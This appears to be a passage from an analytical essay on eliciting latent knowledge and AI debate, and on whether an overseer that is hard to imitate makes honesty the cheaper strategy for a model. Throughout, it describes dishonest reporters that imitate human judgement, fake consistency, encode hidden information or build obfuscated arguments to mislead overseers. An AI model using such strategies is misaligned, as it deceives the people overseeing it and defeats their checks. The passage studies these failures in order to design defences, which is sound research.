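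Discussion can change a group's answers much more on some tasks than on others. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), two rounds of discussion raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 42% to 72% on arithmetic, but only from 55.6% to 57.6% on professional medicine. A model that used its own first answer to predict the arithmetic group's final answer would therefore often be wrong.

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train the benefits of such discussions into one model. Five copies of Qwen3-32B discussed each problem, and smaller models then trained on the results. The best training material was reasoning in which an agent corrected a mistake after criticism from the others. Training improved the smaller models' performance by 4.8% on average, slightly less than discussion did. The improvement averaged 4–6% on the kinds of question they had trained on and 1–3% on new kinds.

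In a pilot study, models trained only on the group's final answers overfitted and generalised poorly. This matters for the engineer because her labels may contain only "safe" or "unsafe". A richer record of the discussion would help the developers train a useful model, but would also help an instrumental model learn how the copies influence her.

Increasing the number of agents from five to 20 gave modest further gains to a student model with 8 billion weights, but one with 0.6 billion gained nothing and sometimes did worse. The benefits also depended on how the group was organised. With AgentVerse, an alternative to debate, the larger student gained at most 0.36 percentage points on mathematics and 0.20 on medical questions.

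*AgentArk* is stronger evidence that a group's reasoning is useful for training than that a model can learn to imitate the group. Luo and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to correct answers, so the students never had to learn the group's mistakes. Most of the students were also much smaller than the agents they learned from, whereas a model learning from its own copies would have the same capacity as they do and would already share their habits.

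Branch-Solve-Merge is closer to the engineer's way of working. One prompt divides a task into parts, separate runs of the model solve the parts, and a final prompt merges the results (*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, 2023). In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues trained models to produce the results of several multi-step methods directly, without written reasoning. This worked for several of the methods, and the trained models gave better direct answers than they had before training. But it failed for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*.

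This difference fits the theory of trees that collapse, since each step of ordinary reasoning needs the result of the one before. The limit may be shifting. Jiang, Lu and colleagues found in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that models trained specifically for long reasoning could absorb some of that reasoning and solve hard problems with almost as little computation as models that answer directly. Ordinary language models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning.

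Imitating the group is much easier for a model that may write as much as the group does. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a single model did better than a group on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same budget for written reasoning. The comparison measured correct answers rather than agreement with the group, but it suggests that, on such questions, the group's advantage comes mostly from its extra writing, which developers could also allow a single model to do.

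## If an overseer is hard to imitate, does honesty become the easier strategy?

Developers might make the engineer and her three copies hard to imitate by capping how much the model may write, so that it can't work through every copy's part. That alone wouldn't make honesty the better strategy. The contrary engineer was impossible to predict, and her labels penalised honest answers as much as dishonest ones.

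In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu compare honest and dishonest models by a score,

L + λC,

where L is the penalty for disagreeing with the labels, C is the complexity or computation the model uses, and λ sets how heavily training charges for it. The lowest score wins. If every label is correct and both models match them all, L is the same for both, and the honest model wins only if its C is lower.

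Suppose imitating the lone engineer takes 20 units of computation per design, and imitating her with the copies takes 50. If an honest answer takes 30 units, honesty takes less computation than imitation only when the copies are included. If it takes 80, imitation takes less with or without them. Adding copies can increase the computation needed for imitation, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for honesty.

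### The guarded diamond

ARC's main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

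ARC therefore adds a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label only the cases where they can tell what happened, and ARC hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in the others.

To specify what could go wrong, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's net that correspond to the diamond's position and converts them into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video. Both give the same answers on the labelled cases.

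ARC tests each idea with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a conceivable world where that method would produce a dishonest reporter. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method. The counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but ARC doesn't estimate how often it would.

### What the assisted human still misses

One idea is to have the vault's operator supply the labels, since the operator knows about any trick they plan. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this label wrong, but one that checks all hundred flaws gets it right while still reasoning entirely with human concepts. That second reporter fails only when the trick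 relies on something outside those concepts, such as a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could teach an operator about transistors, for example, so that she understands more and can label harder cases. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that amplification, debate or a similar method produces honest assistants that work as well as anyone could hope. But the dishonest reporter would then imitate the best understanding that a human with assistants can reach, so it would still match every label she can give.

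In the bridge example also, if one of the copies learns to check the riverbed, the engineer labels the washed-out pier "unsafe", and so does a good imitation of her.

She and the copies might still miss some flaws, because gradient descent and science produce knowledge in different ways, and either could require less compute. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the predictor, so the assistants could run out of compute before they catch up with the predictor.

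People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world gradient descent finds most useful for prediction. ARC calls this imitative generalization. In the worst case, though, the best picture has no variable for diamonds. People could then predict the video perfectly and still not know how to label it, like someone who has the program that simulates our universe but can't tell which part of the running code is the diamond.

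### Charging for complexity

If better labels aren't enough, training has to favor the direct translator for some other reason, such as simplicity. The translator seems shorter because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the human simulator needs a complete description of how people think the world works and how they draw conclusions.

ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's length depends only on the human, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The dictionary can keep growing with no obvious limit. ARC works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while imaginary people see only coarse counts of live cells and talk about objects that move, flicker or stand still. A reporter that translates has to specify the exact pattern of cells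 that makes up each object, and this description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A reporter that simulates the people needs only their rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the dishonest reporter is simpler.

This problem is more general than the one in Christiano's earlier bit count, where the instrumental head was short because it could look up people in the world model. Here the reporter contains its own description of people, and imitation can still be shorter than honest reporting.

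### Charging for computation

Computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video. The predictor has already done its own inference, and the translator may be able to reuse the result.

Translation can also be slow if the predictor's net has 10^13 variables and a question depends on many of them, even when each variable needs little work. If human inference is easy, the time it takes stays fixed as the predictor grows, while translation takes longer, so the human simulator is again faster for a large enough predictor.

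To make honesty the easier strategy, developers would need questions that the predictor has already answered and that a human simulator would have to work out again. If the video shows an encrypted message, working out the original text could take impractically long, but the predictor can't read the message either, so both reporters fail. ARC didn't rule out that a clever dataset could contain enough suitable questions.

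AI helpers might make an overseer hard to imitate. Christiano pictured helpers that share the predictor's weights and so add little complexity, but even these can make the assisted human slower to imitate.

A reply in the discussion beneath the report gave another reason why honesty could have a larger advantage in computation time than in complexity. The direct translator can save at most the complexity of the human's model, which stays fixed however large the predictor becomes. In time, it can save up to all the computation that inference in the human's model uses, and developers can increase that amount whenever they have faster computers.

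ARC also considered penalizing the reporter for the parts of the predictor's calculation that it relies on. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. A human simulator needs the finished video, since a person might notice a clue near the end, such as a tear in the picture in front of the camera.

In the counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later finds out whether the theft is possible. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet determined whether it will be. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so is faster than an honest one. In the bridge example, if nobody has asked a copy to examine the riverbed, a model may likewise predict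 three favourable reports long before it has calculated what the river will do.

### Answers that have to fit together

A human simulator treats each case separately, so comparing its answers across many cases might expose it. In ARC's example, the vault stops 1% of robberies and tampers with the camera in another 1%, so the diamond appears safe in about 2% of them. The vault can also repeatedly read the same location in memory, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When it does this, the chance of tampering is 49%, which the predictor has learned but people haven't.

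In these cases the diamond appears safe half the time. When it does, a person would think that either the vault stopped the robber or somebody tampered with the camera, and would consider the two about equally likely. A human simulator reproduces this judgement, so over many such cases it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both 0.5% of the time, as expected if they are independent. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that report the two together less often than independence would predict.

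To pass many checks of this kind, a dishonest reporter has to consider inputs that it isn't currently answering about. ARC compares this to a result about provers, powerful systems that try to convince a weak checker of a claim. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using memory that grows only polynomially with the question's length, which limits what the checker can verify. If there are two provers that can't communicate, neither knows what the checker has asked the other. They generally can't construct a consistent false story even in exponential time, so honesty is the best strategy for many more claims.

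Copies of a model fit this setup fairly well. Like the provers in the theory, they can settle on a common strategy in advance, in their case through shared weights, but neither copy sees the other's question.

The analogy fails if the reporter learns to play what ARC calls the "look consistent game". ARC suspects that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. Cheating could also take little computation. To fake the right correlations, the reporter mainly needs information about where human expectations are wrong, and a medium-sized model of the world might provide it. Suppose the human's net has size N, the medium-sized one 2N and the predictor's 10^12 × N. Running the medium-sized model a million times would take about 2,000,000 × N steps, which is 1/500,000 of the computation in one pass through the predictor's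 net. ARC described its argument as "very far from watertight" and thought that some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

### Honesty as a useful shortcut

ARC would be satisfied if the reporter with the best score had to contain a direct translator as one of its parts, even if that reporter were not always honest. The fast reporter in the robbery example might work this way, translating honestly when that is the quickest way to an answer and otherwise predicting what people will believe. Similarly, an instrumental model may assess the steel correctly because this is the easiest way to predict the materials report, and still call the bridge safe when the river will destroy it.

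Developers would then have to separate the honest part from the rest. ARC suggests giving an assisted human the same task as the reporter, scored the same way, and searching for information that helps her do well. If a direct translator is among the most useful information, the search should find it. She could then stop trying to score well and use the translator to give true answers.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that improved penalties would typically produce dishonest reporters with a translator inside. The last step also requires the translator to be in a form people can use. A network that blends the translator with other tricks might be easier to train, and nobody could then simply remove the tricks.

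So copies only have to make honest translation worth learning on some questions, rather than make dishonesty harder on every question.

### A prize for better ideas

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new training methods. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The prizes went to proposals that ARC thought overcame every counterexample it had listed so far. ARC then described further counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

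Several entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers carry a lot of information in a simple form, so they should be useful. But a reporter could encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The other AI could learn the code, and the answers would then be useful even if they were false.

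Another proposal was to train a model on a series of overseers, each more careful than the last, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objects that the model may extrapolate only to an overseer somewhat better than any in the data. For example, training on the engineer with one copy, then three, then nine might produce a model that predicts her verdict with 27 copies, including the mistakes she would still make.

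Other entrants proposed training a reporter alongside a predictor that improves in small steps. The first reporter might be honest because a simple predictor is easy to translate, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This works less well if the predictor develops an entirely new way of making predictions and gradually gives it more weight. An honest reporter needs a new translator for that method even while the method has little influence, and adding a human simulator could be simpler.

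Many entrants also proposed AI assistants. ARC replied that its human simulator already imitates the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps them train the next, and so on. ARC accepted that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to learn, or might even be right about everything. But anyone who relies on this needs a new argument for why the process is complex and why its complexity matters in predicting the training labels. Christiano's suggestion that a model can't easily simulate its peers addresses the first point but not the second, because a model may be able to predict the labels without simulating anyone.

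### A theorem about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows link facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent knows that fact when it decides. Developers can't reward an answer directly for matching a fact they don't observe, so the diagram has no arrow from that fact to the reward.

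Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, always correctly, so the AI earns the same reward for predicting whether the code is correct as for predicting what she will say. They call an agent that predicts what she will say an evaluation simulator. Later the AI receives code with failures too subtle for her to detect.

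They prove two results about robustly capable agents, which choose the best policy under every change to their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the outcome depends on the training method. A method that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

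The second result doesn't rule out the approach in this section, since penalizing computation is one way of not being indifferent. The first result applies only to learnable mistakes, which suggests a use for an unpredictable overseer. But the proofs assume that agents make perfect use of what they know, so they ignore differences in how much computation is needed. They also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so they omit the translation problem that made honesty computationally demanding in ARC's examples.

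### When the honest side can't find the error

Everything so far assumes that the assisted overseer labels the hard cases correctly. Long chains of reasoning can make those labels less reliable. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which people played the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

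Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and nobody knows how to find those in a reasonable time. If the judge picks one range to examine, the dishonest debater splits it in the same way.

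A judge could perhaps learn to distrust this trick, because testing a number is much easier than factoring it, but the physics arguments offered no similar clue. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If 30 steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%.

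Barnes and Christiano expect the same difficulty with amplification. Suppose the engineer combines a thousand reports, and an error in one of them reverses her verdict. The size of the investigation makes her hard to imitate, but it also makes her hard to correct, because no copy can tell which report contains the error. A model that correctly concludes that the bridge will fall then loses points for saying so.

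A partial remedy was to save a copy of a debater whenever it made a claim, so that its opponent could question the copy later. The copy didn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to, so a dishonest debater had to commit to the details early or risk contradicting itself. In theory, this extends the problems debate can solve from those that need a limited amount of memory (the class PSPACE) to the much larger class NEXP.

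But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano think that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have enough computing power to verify. The comparison with separated provers has a similar limitation, because a rule that exposes liars is of little use if the honest side lacks the computing power to answer the questions.

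Writing out every argument in full isn't practical either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a calculation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Debaters therefore have to follow one path through the argument and may miss an error on another path.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find a hidden error. One AI, the prover, answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the next round examines that subclaim in the same way. After the last round, a human judges a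 claim small enough to check. In each round, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction correctly, and loses them if it didn't.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's error is only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten more subclaims, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, even though nobody has found it.

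The estimator also has to work against cleverer provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable one exists by constructing it from the prover. Their estimator can consult the prover's strategy at every step of its calculation, and on average the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true ones. In this scheme copies help the honest side directly, and the scheme doesn't depend on the prover failing to imitate a human.

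The cost grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each round, d is the number of levels, n is the length of the input, and η is the advantage the prover may still have. With three subclaims, 2^(3q) is 512. With ten it is about a billion, so the estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only if each step has few parts. The construction also uses the correct answers, which developers don't have. It proves that a good estimator exists, and training would have to find one by other means.

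An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose the engineer approves a bridge only if the reports on loads, materials and wind are all favourable, and all three should be. One wrong report would reverse her verdict, so ρ is 3. If she instead followed the majority of three separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, two would have to be wrong to reverse it, and ρ would be 1.5.

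The difference matters because the honest prover's guaranteed average gain is 1/ρ^(d+1). With four levels, this is about 0.13 for the argument by majority but only 0.004 for the one that needs every report, so training would have to detect a much weaker signal in the second case.

The rules reject a true conclusion if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also guarantee only that training rewards correct answers on average, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

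Barnes admired the result but didn't think it solved her original examples, because the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent evidence.

### What else has to be true

An engineer who is hard to imitate makes honesty the easier strategy only if the model can report what it knows about the bridge with less computation than it needs to predict her. This is most likely if the model has already worked out what will happen to the bridge, and if its concepts are close enough to hers that translating them still takes little computation as the model grows. There must also be no other dishonest strategy that takes less computation than honesty, including one that recognises early that all three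 reports will be favourable.

For honesty to gain an advantage, training also has to penalize the extra computation that imitation uses. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 bits per unit of computation, and imitation takes 50 units per design while honesty takes 30. The honest model then gains 0.02 bits on every design. It loses about 6.6 bits, by the earlier figure, for each predictable mistake in the labels, so its advantage disappears when about three designs in a thousand have one. This advantage grows with the dataset, unlike the fixed one in Christiano's bit count, so the error rate matters rather than the total number of mistakes.

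*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that safety arguments based on debate need further assumptions about training and deployment to show that winning debaters are honest. It adds that even honest debaters may reveal information they shouldn't.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the engineer must judge the difficult designs correctly even though the model can't guess her verdict. Verdicts are hardest to guess when they follow long investigations, but those are also where an undetected error can do the most damage. Developers would therefore need designs on which the engineer and her copies reliably find the truth through a long investigation that the model can't shorten, and for which the model already has the answer for another reason.
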